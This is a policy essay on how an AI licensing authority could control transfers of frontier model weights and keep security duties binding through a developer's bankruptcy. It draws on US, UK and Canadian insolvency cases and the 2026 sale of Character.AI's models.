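Frontier developers often raise money and change suppliers. While the CMA was investigating Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, Microsoft gained and then gave up a non-voting observer seat on OpenAI's board. OpenAI also raised $6.6 billion from investors, borrowed from a group of banks and renegotiated its main computing contract. Under a trigger as broad as "any change in influence", OpenAI might have needed consent five times in about 14 months. If each review had taken as long as the NRC's review of Vistra, the reviews would have overlapped for much of that period.

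A delay in financing can also make the weights less secure. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) reports that Anthropic is burning billions of dollars. A developer in that position might run short of cash while waiting for consent, and then cut its security spending.

Suppliers would face reviews too. Alongside Anthropic's listing, Google bought about $10 billion of Anthropic's shares and Broadcom, which supplies Anthropic with computing equipment, bought about $1 billion, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). Google's purchase also reduced the further financing that Anthropic could request from it from $20 billion to $10 billion. An authority that examined every change in a supplier's financial leverage over a developer would have had to assess both purchases before Anthropic received the money.

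A vague test is slow to apply. The CMA says there is no "bright line" between material influence and actual control, and it took almost 15 months to decide which of the two Microsoft had over OpenAI. The terms of their partnership kept changing while it decided. A wide power to hold up financing would also give the authority more chances to demand unrelated favours, as critics accused the FCC of doing with Paramount.

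### Thresholds that could separate the two

The avoidance argument is strongest for copies of the weights, because the authority can't undo a delivery. The rules could therefore require consent, whatever the price, before another legal person gets a copy it can run without the holder's help. This would cover Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models, but not customers who only send questions over the internet or a cloud host that can't read the files. Encryption might not stop a determined host with physical access to the machines from reading the files, so the host's exemption should depend on a technical inspection as well as the hosting contract.

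The authority could require consent for a change of control, when someone reaches 50% of the votes or gains the right to appoint most of the directors. If the same people remain in charge, as in the xAI merger and Anthropic's listing, advance notice might be enough, provided the authority could demand a full review if the security arrangements would change. Ordinary trading in a listed developer's shares would need no filing.

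Percentage thresholds work less well for smaller stakes. A 25% threshold would cover Microsoft's stake in OpenAI but a 30% threshold would not, although Microsoft would have the same access to the weights either way. Amazon's $50 billion investment would fall below both. American investment screening offers a better model, because for certain sensitive businesses it also covers foreign investors with small stakes if they get a board or observer seat, access to non-public technical information or a say in important decisions. An AI authority could require notice from any investor that has such rights or is the exclusive supplier of computing. It would then have, say, 30 days to decide whether to open a review.

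Staff departures need a separate threshold because they can happen without a sale. The licence could name the few people responsible for securing the weights and require a notice if, for example, half of them left within six months. Any such number would be somewhat arbitrary, but the requirement would have made Inflection report its position before a competition authority asked.

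## Which obligations survive the holder's insolvency?

Suppose Lab A runs out of money. It owes its lenders $2 billion, rents the data centre where it keeps Model M, and files under Chapter 11, the part of American bankruptcy law that lets a company reorganise its debts or sell itself while it keeps operating. In June 2026, Morgan Lewis' *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI* found virtually no bankruptcy cases to guide courts on AI assets. The case of Builder.ai, a company accused of exaggerating its AI, focused more on alleged fraud and did little to settle the law. *AI Assets in Bankruptcy*, by Chafetz, Mushahwar and colleagues, discusses companies that build on another firm's model and deliberately leaves out debtors that developed their own, as Lab A did. The best guides are therefore older cases about waste oil, radio licences and reactors.

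### The first day

When Lab A files for bankruptcy, almost everything it owns becomes part of an estate, which is property the law reserves for creditors. Its managers normally stay in charge as the "debtor in possession", and its engineers keep their passwords. As Chafetz and colleagues explain, the estate gets only the interests and permitted uses that the company already had, so a legal ban on publishing the weights applies to the estate too.

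But the managers must now run the company for its creditors, and they need the court's approval for anything outside ordinary business. Lab A will probably also need a new loan to operate during the case. Lenders in Chapter 11 usually insist on a detailed budget, so a lender that the authority has never vetted could decide whether Lab A can keep paying its security team. If creditors prove fraud or gross mismanagement, the court can replace the managers with a trustee, who would control the weights even if the trustee did not know how to secure them.

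A federal statute, 28 U.S.C. 959(b), requires a trustee or debtor in possession to manage property according to the valid laws of the state where the property is located, and federal law binds them too. If Lab A's conditions were part of American law, Lab A would have to keep Model M secure and report incidents throughout the bankruptcy. An international agreement might not be enough by itself, so Congress would need to write the conditions into a statute. If the conditions existed only in a contract between Lab A and the authority, Lab A might be able to reject the contract as a burden on the estate, and the authority would then have only a claim for damages.

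### Regulators and the automatic stay

Filing also triggers a stay, which stops creditors from suing Lab A, collecting old debts or seizing its property. The Senate report reproduced with the U.S. Code's *Automatic stay* calls it a breathing spell. The stay covers any act to take control of the estate's property, so the data centre's owner would risk breaking the law if it wiped Lab A's disks over unpaid rent. The rule protects creditors even when deletion would be safest for everyone else.

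Section 362(b)(4) makes an exception for a government enforcing its police or regulatory power. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Bankruptcy And The Government As Regulator*, an archived manual for its lawyers, describes two tests: whether the government is protecting the public or its own financial interest, and whether the case serves public policy or settles private rights. An order to withdraw Model M should pass both. The government may also sue for a fine, but it can't collect the money outside the bankruptcy.

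An order can fall within the exception even if it is expensive to obey. In *Penn Terra* (1984), a federal appeals court let Pennsylvania make a bankrupt coal company repair its mining sites, because the state was trying to prevent harm rather than collect payment. The line between enforcing safety and collecting money is still disputed. In November 2024, a bankruptcy court held that the stay covered Wyoming's fine against a gas company, Black Diamond, for failing to meet reporting and payment duties, according to an American Bankruptcy Institute summary. A district court took up the case in 2025, and *Stay Doesn't Shield Debtor from Safety-Driven Enforcement Actions* (Kotler and Heaton, 2026) presents its ruling as a win for regulators.

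Until 1998, the exception did not expressly cover acts to control a bankrupt company's property, and in 1995 a bankruptcy court held that a regulator needed permission before revoking a dog track's racing licence. Congress widened the exception in the law that carried out the Chemical Weapons Convention. A supporter of the change had argued, in a statement that ABI keeps, that the government must be able to control and seize chemical weapons even if their maker files for bankruptcy.

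The exception now covers a "governmental unit" and any organisation exercising authority under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The Bankruptcy Code's definition of a governmental unit includes foreign governments but does not mention international bodies, and Congress evidently thought it needed to mention the chemical weapons inspectors separately. Without a similar amendment, an international AI authority might have to act through an American agency or ask the bankruptcy court for permission.

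A bankruptcy court can also halt a regulator's action that the stay does not cover. The Justice Department's manual describes one such case, in which the court stopped an action by the commodities regulator because it would have distracted the debtors from reorganising and they were unlikely to repeat the conduct. Lab A would have trouble using that argument while Model M was still on its servers.

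### Debts and duties

Bankruptcy can cancel a debt, but it does not excuse future violations of the law. This distinction is difficult to apply because many legal duties cost money to fulfil. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Ohio v. Kovacs* (1985), William Kovacs, who ran a company with a hazardous waste site, had agreed to a court order to clean it up but failed to do so. Ohio had a receiver take over his property and the site. After Kovacs filed for personal bankruptcy, the state sought part of his later income to pay for the clean-up.

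The Court held that the cleanup order had become a debt that bankruptcy could cancel, because the receiver had removed Kovacs from the site and Ohio admitted that it wanted only money from him. But the Court did not cancel the separate ban on bringing in more waste. It added that anyone in possession of the site, including a buyer from a bankruptcy trustee, must obey Ohio's environmental laws.

Ohio weakened its position by taking over the work. An AI authority could make the same mistake by sending its own staff to guard Model M and billing Lab A for them. It would then have a money claim and have to compete with other creditors. It would do better to order Lab A to keep guarding the weights.

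Mavrikas, in a paper from St. John's University, finds it still unclear after *Kovacs* when a clean-up order becomes a debt. In 2009 another appeals court held that a clean-up order against Apex Oil had survived the company's bankruptcy, although obeying it would cost about $150 million, because the statute gave the government no right to take money instead. Applied by analogy, the cases suggest this division:

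| Lab A's obligation | Debt or duty? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Pay an overdue licence fee | Debt | The authority claims alongside other creditors |
| Pay a fine for an old security breach | Debt | The authority can fix the amount but not collect it separately |
| Repay the authority for guarding the weights | Debt | The authority may get priority for costs after the filing |
| Keep the weights secure | Continuing duty | It binds the estate while the estate has them |
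| Not publish the weights | Continuing duty | It binds the estate, and a buyer if the statute covers buyers |
| Withdraw Model M on order | Continuing duty | The authority can enforce it despite the stay |

Only individuals can have their debts cancelled in a liquidation bankruptcy, so a company that liquidates still owes its debts. This helps the authority very little, because by then the company has nothing left to pay with.

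### Can the authority cancel the licence?

In 1996 the phone company NextWave won 63 radio licences with bids of $4.74 billion, most of which it was to pay in instalments. The licences stated that they would end automatically if it did not pay in full and on time, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's brief for the government, *NextWave Personal Communications Inc. v. FCC*. NextWave could not raise the money and filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in June 1998. The FCC declared the licences cancelled. In January 2001 it resold them for more than $16 billion, according to Urgent Communications' *NextWave wins FCC court battle*.

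The Supreme Court ruled for NextWave in 2003 by eight votes to one. Section 525 of the Bankruptcy Code forbids a government agency to revoke a bankrupt holder's licence "solely because" the holder has not paid a debt that bankruptcy can cancel. The FCC argued that its motive was regulatory because it wanted licence holders with enough money to serve the public. ABI's *High Court Rebukes FCC in NextWave* explains that the Court looked only at what had triggered the cancellation, the missed payment. The Court also held that an obligation to pay is still a debt when the regulator makes it a licence condition.

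Justice Breyer, the only dissenter, thought Congress had not meant to stop the government from repossessing something it had sold on credit. His argument has some force, because the licences had more than tripled in value and the ruling let a company that had not paid for them keep the gain. But the FCC had chosen to act as both lender and regulator, and the majority would not let it use its regulatory powers to avoid the limits that apply to other lenders.

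Section 525 also bars an agency from revoking a licence solely because the holder has filed for bankruptcy. If the section applied to the authority, a condition that ended Lab A's licence on the day the lab filed would probably be unenforceable. Congress could make an exception, as it has for three agricultural statutes. Under one of those statutes, a fruit and vegetable dealer's licence ends when a bankruptcy court cancels the dealer's debts, unless the Agriculture Secretary decides otherwise.

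Revocation for poor security is different, even if Lab A's security is poor because it has no money. Stevens (2003) wrote, in a separate opinion supporting the result in *FCC v. NextWave Personal Communications Inc*, that a regulator may still cancel a bankrupt company's licence if the company cannot meet the licence's other conditions. He quoted a Senate report that would also let regulators consider future financial ability, provided they apply the same test to everyone. In an air safety case described in the Justice Department's manual, a bankruptcy court blocked the Federal Aviation Administration from revoking the operating certificate of the bankrupt airline Horizon Air, but a district court lifted the block in 1993 and upheld the revocation.

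So the authority should not cancel Lab A's licence for a missed licence payment. If Lab A's guards left because it had not paid them, the authority could act on the missing guards, but it would still have to decide what revoking the licence would achieve. Lab A would still have the same files, and losing the licence might put off a buyer who would have paid for the business and kept the staff.

### The Second Thursday doctrine

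In 1970 the FCC made an exception for a bankrupt radio company, Second Thursday, to its policy of blocking sales while the seller's fitness is in doubt. Under the resulting doctrine, the FCC may approve a sale if the people accused of misconduct will have no part in the new business and will gain nothing from the sale, or so little that the interests of innocent creditors outweigh their gain.

The FCC applied the doctrine to MobileMedia, a paging company that had falsely reported building hundreds of transmitters. MobileMedia filed for bankruptcy in 1997, and two years later the FCC let a rival, Arch, take it over. The managers responsible for the false reports had to be out of the business, and the old shareholders could not profit.

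A similar exception would suit AI models better than revocation in some cases. If the authority found that Lab A's directors had hidden a theft of weights, it could let a qualified buyer take over Model M and bar the directors from the proceeds. The weights would leave a company that could not guard them, and the creditors would get some of their money back. But lenders who knew they could recover their money after a scandal would have less reason to ask about security before lending. The FCC accepts this drawback for radio licences, but it is more serious when the misconduct could lead to a leak that nobody can reverse.

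### Selling Model M free and clear

If Lab A cannot reorganise, it will probably sell Model M under section 363 of the Bankruptcy Code. The court can approve a free-and-clear sale if one of five conditions holds, for example if the lender consents or could be legally compelled to accept money instead of the property. The lender's rights then move from the weights to the sale proceeds.

A sale of this kind removes claims on the property, including many that a buyer would otherwise inherit from the seller, but the buyer must still obey the law. For example, a sale order may protect the buyer of a model from copyright claims over how the bankrupt company trained it, but the buyer can still be liable for what it does with the model afterwards (Spencer Fane, *The New Distressed Asset*, 2026). The passage on buyers in *Kovacs* supports the same conclusion for safety rules, and government lawyers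 often ask for a paragraph in the sale order that preserves the government's regulatory powers.

Whether Company C has to meet Lab A's obligations therefore depends mostly on the statute. If the law requires anyone who has frontier weights to secure them, Company C must do so from the day it receives them. If the law covers only the company that trained the model, as New York's does, Company C has no such duty, even without a court order releasing it. Lab A's contractual promises are the least likely to bind Company C, because a buyer of assets can usually choose which contracts to take on.

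The auction can also put the weights at risk. Lab A's managers want as many bidders as possible, and each will want to examine the model before bidding. The managers also want to finish quickly, because the estate pays for staff and computing until the sale closes. If keeping Model M secure cost $3 million a month, a review as long as the NRC's review of Vistra would cost the creditors $16.5 million. But a consent rule would improve the choice of buyer, since a high bid is worth little if the authority is likely to refuse the bidder.

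Bankruptcy law provides for an outside adviser on some sales of personal information, but nobody has a similar role for dangerous technology. When a company wants to sell personal information in breach of its own privacy policy, the court can appoint an ombudsman to report on the sale. The judge must consider the report, but the ombudsman cannot veto the sale.

Lab A can sell the original but may be unable to get Company D's copy back. If Lab A rejects the intellectual-property licence, section 365(n) generally lets Company D keep using the technology it already has. That protection covers trade secrets, so it does not depend on copyright.

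If Company D goes bankrupt instead, it may need Lab A's consent to pass the licence on. Morgan Lewis explains that courts have applied this rule to non-exclusive intellectual-property licences, and that in some parts of the country a bankrupt company cannot even keep such a licence without consent. This is in effect a private consent rule, but it comes from patent and copyright law, which may not protect weights, and Lab A could consent for a fee.

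### What a lender could seize

Lab A's lenders may have taken security over "all assets", which usually includes trade secrets and other intangible property. Chafetz and colleagues say the first questions are whether the debtor owns its AI assets and whether a security interest can attach to them. Lab A trained Model M itself, so the lenders' position is fairly good even without copyright. They can protect their priority against other creditors by filing a public notice, without holding a copy of the weights. Many US states have adopted newer rules for digital assets that one person can exclusively control, such as bitcoin, but these probably do not cover model weights, because anyone with access can copy them.

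The lender's rights after a default depend on what secures the loan. Security over the model lets the lender sell Lab A's rights in it, but the lender would need Lab A's cooperation or a court order to obtain the files. Security over the servers could also give the lender the files, unless someone wiped or encrypted the disks first. If Lab A's parent company pledged its shares in Lab A, the lender could take the shares, replace the directors and gain control without moving the files. The authority would treat the first two cases as direct transfers and the third as an indirect one.

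Chapter 11 pauses the seizure of Lab A's own property, but the lender could still get the model at an auction, where it can normally bid the debt it is owed instead of cash. Because it is owed $2 billion in secured debt, it could outbid a well-run laboratory offering $500 million. Model M would then belong to an investment fund that had no data centre and probably wanted to resell it quickly.

Lenders have an incentive to prevent leaks, since a leak would end the model's trade secret protection and could wipe out their collateral. The court can also order Lab A to protect the collateral's value, which might mean paying the guards. This protection lasts only while the lender expects to recover more from the model than it costs to protect. An old model could be worth too little for the lender to protect and still be dangerous.

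### How nuclear regulators handle it

The NRC has rules for most of these problems. When a reactor licensee, its parent or certain affiliates enter bankruptcy, the licensee must immediately notify the NRC in writing, naming the court and the filing date. Under 10 CFR 50.81, the NRC gives general consent in advance to mortgages and other liens on reactors, so a lender needs no approval to make the loan. But the lender may not take possession of the plant until the NRC has given it a licence or approved a transfer.

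FirstEnergy Solutions, which owned the four reactors that Vistra later bought, tested these arrangements when it filed under Chapter 11 on 31 March 2018, days after announcing that it planned to close all four. The reactors kept running under NRC supervision. The company's first plan would have released its parent, FirstEnergy Corp., from a wide range of claims, and government agencies objected that these could include claims for the cost of cleaning up power plants. In April 2019 the judge refused to let that plan go forward.

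Under the final plan, FirstEnergy Solutions' creditors exchanged their claims for shares in the company. This changed who controlled the reactors, so it needed the consent of the NRC, which agreed in December 2019. The company left bankruptcy two months later as Energy Harbor. Being owed money did not by itself give any creditor the right to run a reactor.

The nuclear rules worked partly because the plants were still selling electricity and because the decommissioning money was in trusts that creditors could not reach. Lab A might have customers too, but they could move to a competitor within days of the filing. A rule like 10 CFR 50.81 would still stop an unlicensed lender from taking the weights, but it would not provide money to look after them in the meantime.

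### Abandonment

A trustee may abandon property that costs the estate more than it is worth. Quanta Resources, a waste-oil company, had two sites, in New York and New Jersey, holding 470,000 gallons of oil contaminated with PCBs, which are toxic chemicals. After trying to sell the New York site, its trustee abandoned it, withdrew the 24-hour guards and shut down the fire-suppression system. New York spent about $2.5 million on the clean-up.

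In *Midlantic National Bank v. New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection* (1986), the U.S. Supreme Court held by five votes to four that a bankruptcy trustee may not abandon property in breach of a law reasonably designed to protect public health or safety from identified hazards. Before allowing abandonment, the bankruptcy court must set conditions that adequately protect the public. In a footnote, the Court called this exception to the trustee's power to abandon property narrow and limited it to "imminent and identifiable harm", which excludes speculative future breaches of the law.

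The authority would argue that Model M's case is like Quanta's, because in both a trustee withdrew the guards from something dangerous. Creditors would reply that Quanta's containers were already leaking, whereas Model M harms nobody until someone steals and misuses it. Their argument could well succeed if the law banned only the misuse of models. If the law made it illegal to leave frontier weights unguarded, the breach would happen as soon as the guards left, and a court could hardly call it speculative.

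Justice Rehnquist, dissenting, thought that notice was normally enough because the authorities could then provide security themselves. He would have considered an exception for a real emergency that only the trustee could prevent, such as dynamite on a furnace in a school basement. New York could send guards to Quanta's fenced site, but an AI authority that received a notice would also need the passwords, a list of the copies and the help of engineers who might already have left. Lab A's trustee may therefore be closer to Rehnquist's exception than Quanta's was.

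### England, Scotland and Canada

English law makes it easier to give up a failed company's licence. A liquidator, the official who winds up the company, can disclaim unprofitable or burdensome property, which ends the company's rights and duties in it. In *Celtic Extraction* (1999), the Court of Appeal held that a waste management licence counted as property, partly because it was valuable and the holder could transfer it. The liquidators could therefore disclaim the licence, along with the company's duties under it. The Environment Agency argued that polluters should pay, but the court did not think this principle required a polluter's unpaid creditors to pay.

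Under that reasoning, a liquidator might disclaim Model M's licence while the weights were still on Lab A's servers. The five conditions would end, though a separate law against having frontier weights without a licence could still apply. *Celtic Extraction* also creates a problem for a transfer rule, because the easier it is for Lab A to sell its licence, the more the licence looks like property that an English liquidator can disclaim.

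Scotland's highest civil court reached the opposite result in the case of the Scottish Coal Company, which went into liquidation in 2013 with several opencast mines. The liquidators wanted to give up land and its environmental licences because restoring the sites would have used up money meant for creditors. A judge allowed this, but the higher court reversed the decision that December. The English power to disclaim does not extend to Scotland, and the court found no other rule that would let the liquidators abandon the land or escape the licences.

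Canada has gone furthest in putting public duties ahead of creditors. The Supreme Court of Canada's *Orphan Well Association v. Grant Thornton Ltd* (2019), usually known as *Redwater*, concerned an insolvent Alberta oil company with over a hundred wells, pipelines and facilities. Most of the wells were dry. The company's trustee wanted to sell the productive sites to repay creditors and disown the rest, which would have cost millions of dollars more to dismantle than they were worth. The majority held that the estate owed a duty to the public and nearby landowners to dismantle those sites, and had to use the sale money for this before paying any creditor. Two judges dissented because they thought federal bankruptcy law let the trustee disown the sites.

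The law firm BLG (2019) notes that the case also concerned the regulator's power to set conditions when a bankrupt company transfers its licences. Alberta's regulator can refuse a transfer if the company has not met its responsibilities, which stops a trustee from selling the good wells and leaving the bad ones behind. An AI authority with this power could block Lab A's sale of Model M until the estate had secured or deleted the lab's older models.

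*Redwater* does not give every regulator's order a first claim on the estate. In *AbitibiBowater* (2012), reproduced in Mondaq's *Abitibi Wins*, the same court treated clean-up orders against a paper company as money claims because it was sufficiently certain that the province of Newfoundland and Labrador would do the work itself and seek repayment, which is close to what Ohio did in *Kovacs*. Norton Rose Fulbright's *Expanding Redwater beyond oil and gas* discusses whether other regulators can rely on the newer ruling. An AI authority would have a good argument for relying on *Redwater* if its licence had always included an end-of-life duty to secure or destroy the weights, but Lab A's five conditions include no such duty.

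An international licence could therefore be treated differently in each member state. If Lab A had set up separate companies in London and Calgary, each licensed to hold a copy of Model M, an English liquidator might disclaim one licence while a Canadian trustee had to spend the estate's last money on complying with the other. An agreement on licensing would not fix this unless members also changed their insolvency laws.

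### When nobody is left to pay

Even under *Redwater*, obligations can be met only with money the estate has. Canadian law protects trustees from having to pay a bankrupt company's environmental bills with their own money, and American trustees are not normally expected to fund an empty estate either. If a Chapter 11 case fails, the court usually converts it to Chapter 7, in which a trustee sells what remains and closes the case. The engineers will probably have left by then. Any property the trustee abandons generally goes back to Lab A, which may have no directors, staff or bank account.

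Storing Model M would be cheap. A model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Guarding it requires paid staff to monitor access, update software and respond to attacks. If the authority pays them, it can ask for priority over ordinary creditors, but *Midlantic* left open whether New York would get its money back that way. Even with that priority, secured lenders would usually be paid first from the proceeds of their collateral. The risk that the authority would not be repaid is the main argument for making a developer set money aside while it is still solvent.

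Deletion would end the expense, but a trustee has a duty to get value for the creditors and would be reluctant to destroy an asset that someone might buy. A lender might also claim compensation if the government destroyed its collateral. A dissenting appeals court judge raised a similar constitutional worry in the Quanta case. The trustee would face less legal risk if the authority ordered deletion on a set date unless an approved buyer came forward.

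Anthropic has promised to keep the weights of every model that sees significant use, including internal use, for at least as long as the company exists, according to the newsletter thezvi. The promise would probably continue through a share sale or a Chapter 11 reorganisation, because the company would still exist. But it guarantees nothing beyond the company's lifetime, and because it is a public statement of policy, it would be hard to enforce against a trustee or a buyer of the assets. It also does not provide for anyone to guard the weights, so if a company with this policy failed, its trustee would have to look after years of old models as well as the latest one.

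## What has the sale of Character.AI's models shown?

Character Technologies, the company behind the chatbot app Character.AI, filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 and auctioned its models seven weeks later. More than 40 American states have tried to impose conditions on the sale, so the case gives some idea of whether public duties bind a buyer of models.

The sale is only a partial test of a transfer rule. The company's models were not frontier models, and no authority had licensed them. The states are mostly worried about users' private conversations, and none of the five concerns on the Illinois Attorney General's list is about theft of the weights. The judge also had not approved the sale as of 6 December, and was due to consider it on 7 and 8 December.

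### Seven weeks from filing to auction

The company had more than $50 million in debt and blamed high development costs, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. It had already prepared a deal with Disney, which had signed a services agreement with it in September. The day after the bankruptcy filing, Disney agreed to pay $20 million for an intellectual-property licence to some of the company's technology. Nobody had yet offered to buy the app, the models and the user accounts.

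On 14 October the attorneys general of 39 states and the District of Columbia notified the court of "outstanding regulatory, safety, and privacy issues" that any sale would have to address. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) explains that the states reserved their right to object later and did not yet ask the judge to stop anything. The attorneys general set nine conditions for anyone taking over the platform and its users' data. Rijo's *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (2026) reports that the contract template the company published for bidders on 5 November contained none of them.

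By then the states had lost their first dispute, over the proposed auction rules. The US Trustee, the Justice Department office that oversees bankruptcy cases, had also objected to the rules. At a hearing on 30 October, Judge Brendan Shannon indicated that he would overrule the objections, according to Rijo (2026), in *Judge to overrule 40 states' objections to Character.ai's Disney sale rules*. But the company moved the auction back by eight days, to 1 December, and dropped a clause that would have treated a creditor's silence as consent. The judge approved the rules on 4 November. Under the company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), rivals had until noon on 24 November to bid in a free-and-clear sale of nearly everything the company owned.

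The US Trustee appointed a consumer privacy ombudsman, Lucy Thomson, on 18 November, which was the deadline for most objections to the sale and less than two weeks before the auction. The law may not have required an ombudsman. It requires one only if the bankrupt company had promised not to transfer personal information, and Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026) links to an earlier analysis on the same site which concluded that Character.AI's policy made no such promise. This rule is a poor model for an AI licence, because a company can avoid the safeguard by promising its users less.

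The auction took place 50 days after the bankruptcy filing, and the company expects to close both deals around 31 December, 80 days after the filing. An AI authority that took as long as the NRC did to review Vistra, or the FCC to review EchoStar's sales, would still be examining the buyer when the models were transferred. The company had good reason to sell quickly, since a chatbot app loses value as its users leave. In *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data*, Jones (2026) accepts that the court would want to sell before the assets degraded, but argues that the court should pause the sale until it knows how the company built its models.

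### A buyer formed the day before its selection

Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC was formed in Delaware on 13 November. The next day, Character.AI chose the LLC's $10 million offer as the opening bid for everything Disney was not taking. Those assets included the AI models, the app and the company's accounts with advertising networks, according to *Character.ai users' chats face a $10m sale to Smirks and Pangs* (Rijo, 2026).

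The sale contract named no parent company or investors. It also allowed foreign investors whose names only Character.AI would learn, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users' Private Chats* (2026). On 19 November the company asked the court to let it keep the buyer's financial sponsor secret. It argued that disclosure could expose the sponsor's investment strategy and make it harder to compete in AI, according to Hong's *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (2026).

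The judge approved Smirks and Pangs as lead bidder on 24 November, on condition that Character.AI reveal who was backing the bidder (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*). The backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm, according to *Character.AI 'promised users they would never sell' data, AGs say* (Constantin, 2026). Rival bids were due the same day, and the auction was scheduled for a week later.

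Even then, the public had learned a fund manager's name but not necessarily whose money it was managing. Octave's first fund owns all of Smirks and Pangs, according to *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* (Faisal, 2026). An authority that wanted to know whether someone in a non-member state was behind a bid would need to identify the fund's main investors before the bidder could examine the weights. In this case, the company was still asking for secrecy five days before bids were due.

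The auction also produced a backup bidder, Immersive Holdings, which may buy the platform if the first sale falls through. Under a consent rule, the authority would have to vet the backup bidder as well. Otherwise the model could go to an unvetted company, or the estate would have to pay for storage while the authority started a new review.

### The two winning bids

The company announced the auction results on 2 December in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Smirks and Pangs won the app, brand, website and AI models with a bid of "over $32 million in cash and other valuable consideration". The cash part is $24.7 million, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026), so more than $7 million of the bid is not cash. The buyer had agreed in its November contract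 to take on some of the company's liabilities, which may account for part of the difference.

Disney won a non-exclusive, perpetual intellectual-property licence and certain legal claims for $20 million. Bidding had more than doubled the cash price of the platform, but Disney's price did not change.

These sums are small compared with the roughly $2.7 billion Google reportedly paid for its 2024 deal with Character.AI. A failed developer's models can evidently become cheap enough for a little-known fund to buy, so an authority can't rely on high prices to keep unsuitable buyers away.

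The two bids also involve two of the routes by which Lab A might transfer Model M. Smirks and Pangs is buying the models, which is a direct transfer. Disney gets permanent rights to some of Character.AI's technology, but the announcement describes this only as "certain Company intellectual property", so it is unclear whether Disney will receive any weights. If it does, that would be a second direct transfer. Google may also have had a copy of the older models since 2024. An authority that simply replaced Character.AI's name on a licence with Smirks and Pangs could therefore overlook Disney and Google.

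### What the states asked for and what they got

The states made their main objection to the platform sale in late November. The court docket dates it to 20 November, according to Jones. By then the coalition had grown to 42 attorneys general, representing 41 states and the District of Columbia. They asked the judge to:

1. reject the sale terms and Smirks and Pangs as lead bidder
2. refuse the $350,000 fee that Smirks and Pangs would receive if someone outbid it
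3. leave out children's chats and other sensitive data
4. leave out models trained on that data
5. attach conditions to protect users.

*AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users' Private Chats* (Duncan, 2026) reports that a similar coalition objected separately to Disney's intellectual-property licence.

The table compares the states' main concerns with the contract that Smirks and Pangs signed on 16 November and with what had changed by the time the company announced the results.

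| The states' concern | Contract of 16 November | Position on 2 December |
|---|---|---|
| Children's chats | Included in the sale | The company says no accounts of under-18s will transfer |
| Other sensitive chats | Included | Adults' chat histories still transfer |
| Models trained on sensitive data | Included | Still included |
| Privacy policy and deletion requests | Buyer has no duty to honour them | A general commitment to high privacy standards |
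| Resale of the data | No limit | No limit announced |
| Who owns the buyer | No parent or investors named | Octave named, as the judge required |
| Safety rules for the chatbots | None after closing | A general commitment to high safety standards |

The exclusion of children's accounts is a gain, and the states' objections are the most likely reason for it. But it is narrower than the states' request, which was to exclude chats that users wrote while they were minors. A user who confided in a chatbot at 16 and has since turned 18 no longer has an under-18 account, so those chats may go to the buyer. The chats of a child who gave a false age may also be transferred.

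The November contract was very favourable to the buyer. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, reports that it required a court order that would let the data move without anyone's further consent, protect the buyer from claims over earlier chats, and impose no obligations that the buyer had not accepted. Character.AI made statements in the contract about user consent, age checks and its dealings with regulators, but these expire at closing, so the buyer will generally have no contract claim if they turn out to be false. Users never had a contract claim over these statements.

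However, Smirks and Pangs cannot contract out of the general law. A federal statute restricts what a company may do with personal information about children under 13, whoever collected it first. State consumer law also applies to anyone who runs the service. The attorneys general say that chatbot safety laws in California, Colorado, New York and Connecticut take effect on 1 January 2027, the day after the expected closing. These duties will apply to the new owner because it operates a chatbot, whether or not the contract mentions them.

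Character.AI's own promises have less protection. It had told users that it did not sell their personal information for money. The states argue that the sale would unlawfully break this promise, but the signed contract would not require the buyer to keep it after the sale. Lab A's promises could also lapse in a sale unless a statute bound the buyer directly.

The states also lacked the NRC's power to refuse a sale, so they had to persuade a judge who also had to consider the creditors' interests. According to the states' objection, Character.AI had told bidders about safety failures and possible legal trouble that it had not disclosed to the court or the states. In the sale of a frontier model, bidders might similarly see test results that the regulator never received.

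### Leaving the models out

The request about models goes further than the rest, because removing chats from a database does not remove what a model has learned from them. Character.AI says in its documentation that it trains its models on users' interactions. Kentucky's attorney general alleges that the company collected data from children under 13 without properly verified parental consent and used minors' personal disclosures to improve its model. Jones adds that models can retain personal information and that people can sometimes extract it.

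The states cite as precedents two orders by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency. Everalbum ran a photo storage app and used some customers' pictures to develop facial recognition. The FTC accused it of misleading users about this and of keeping photos after people had deactivated their accounts. The agency's 2021 order made Everalbum delete the improperly held data and the models and algorithms it had built with users' biometric information. In 2022, WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo settled a case over a weight-loss app that children as young as eight had used. They had to pay $1.5 million and destroy both the data collected from children without proper consent and any models or algorithms built with it.

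Lawyers call this remedy algorithmic disgorgement, by analogy with making a wrongdoer give up its profits. If a company only had to delete the data, it could keep the most valuable thing it had made from it. To comply, the company must work out which models it trained on the tainted data, which is difficult if it kept poor records. Character.AI may be able to do this, since the states' filings say it told the proposed buyer that it had records showing broadly where each model's training data came from and which consents applied. Jones wants someone to examine those records before any sale.

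There are good reasons to doubt that the judge will go as far as the FTC did. Everalbum and WW agreed to their orders in settlements, so no court decided whether the FTC could have imposed them on an unwilling company. Character.AI's creditors would bear much of the cost of losing the models, although they did not collect the data. The allegations about children's data also remain unproven. If the company trained most of its models partly on chats with minors, granting the request might leave the app with no models of its own, though a buyer could connect it to someone else's.

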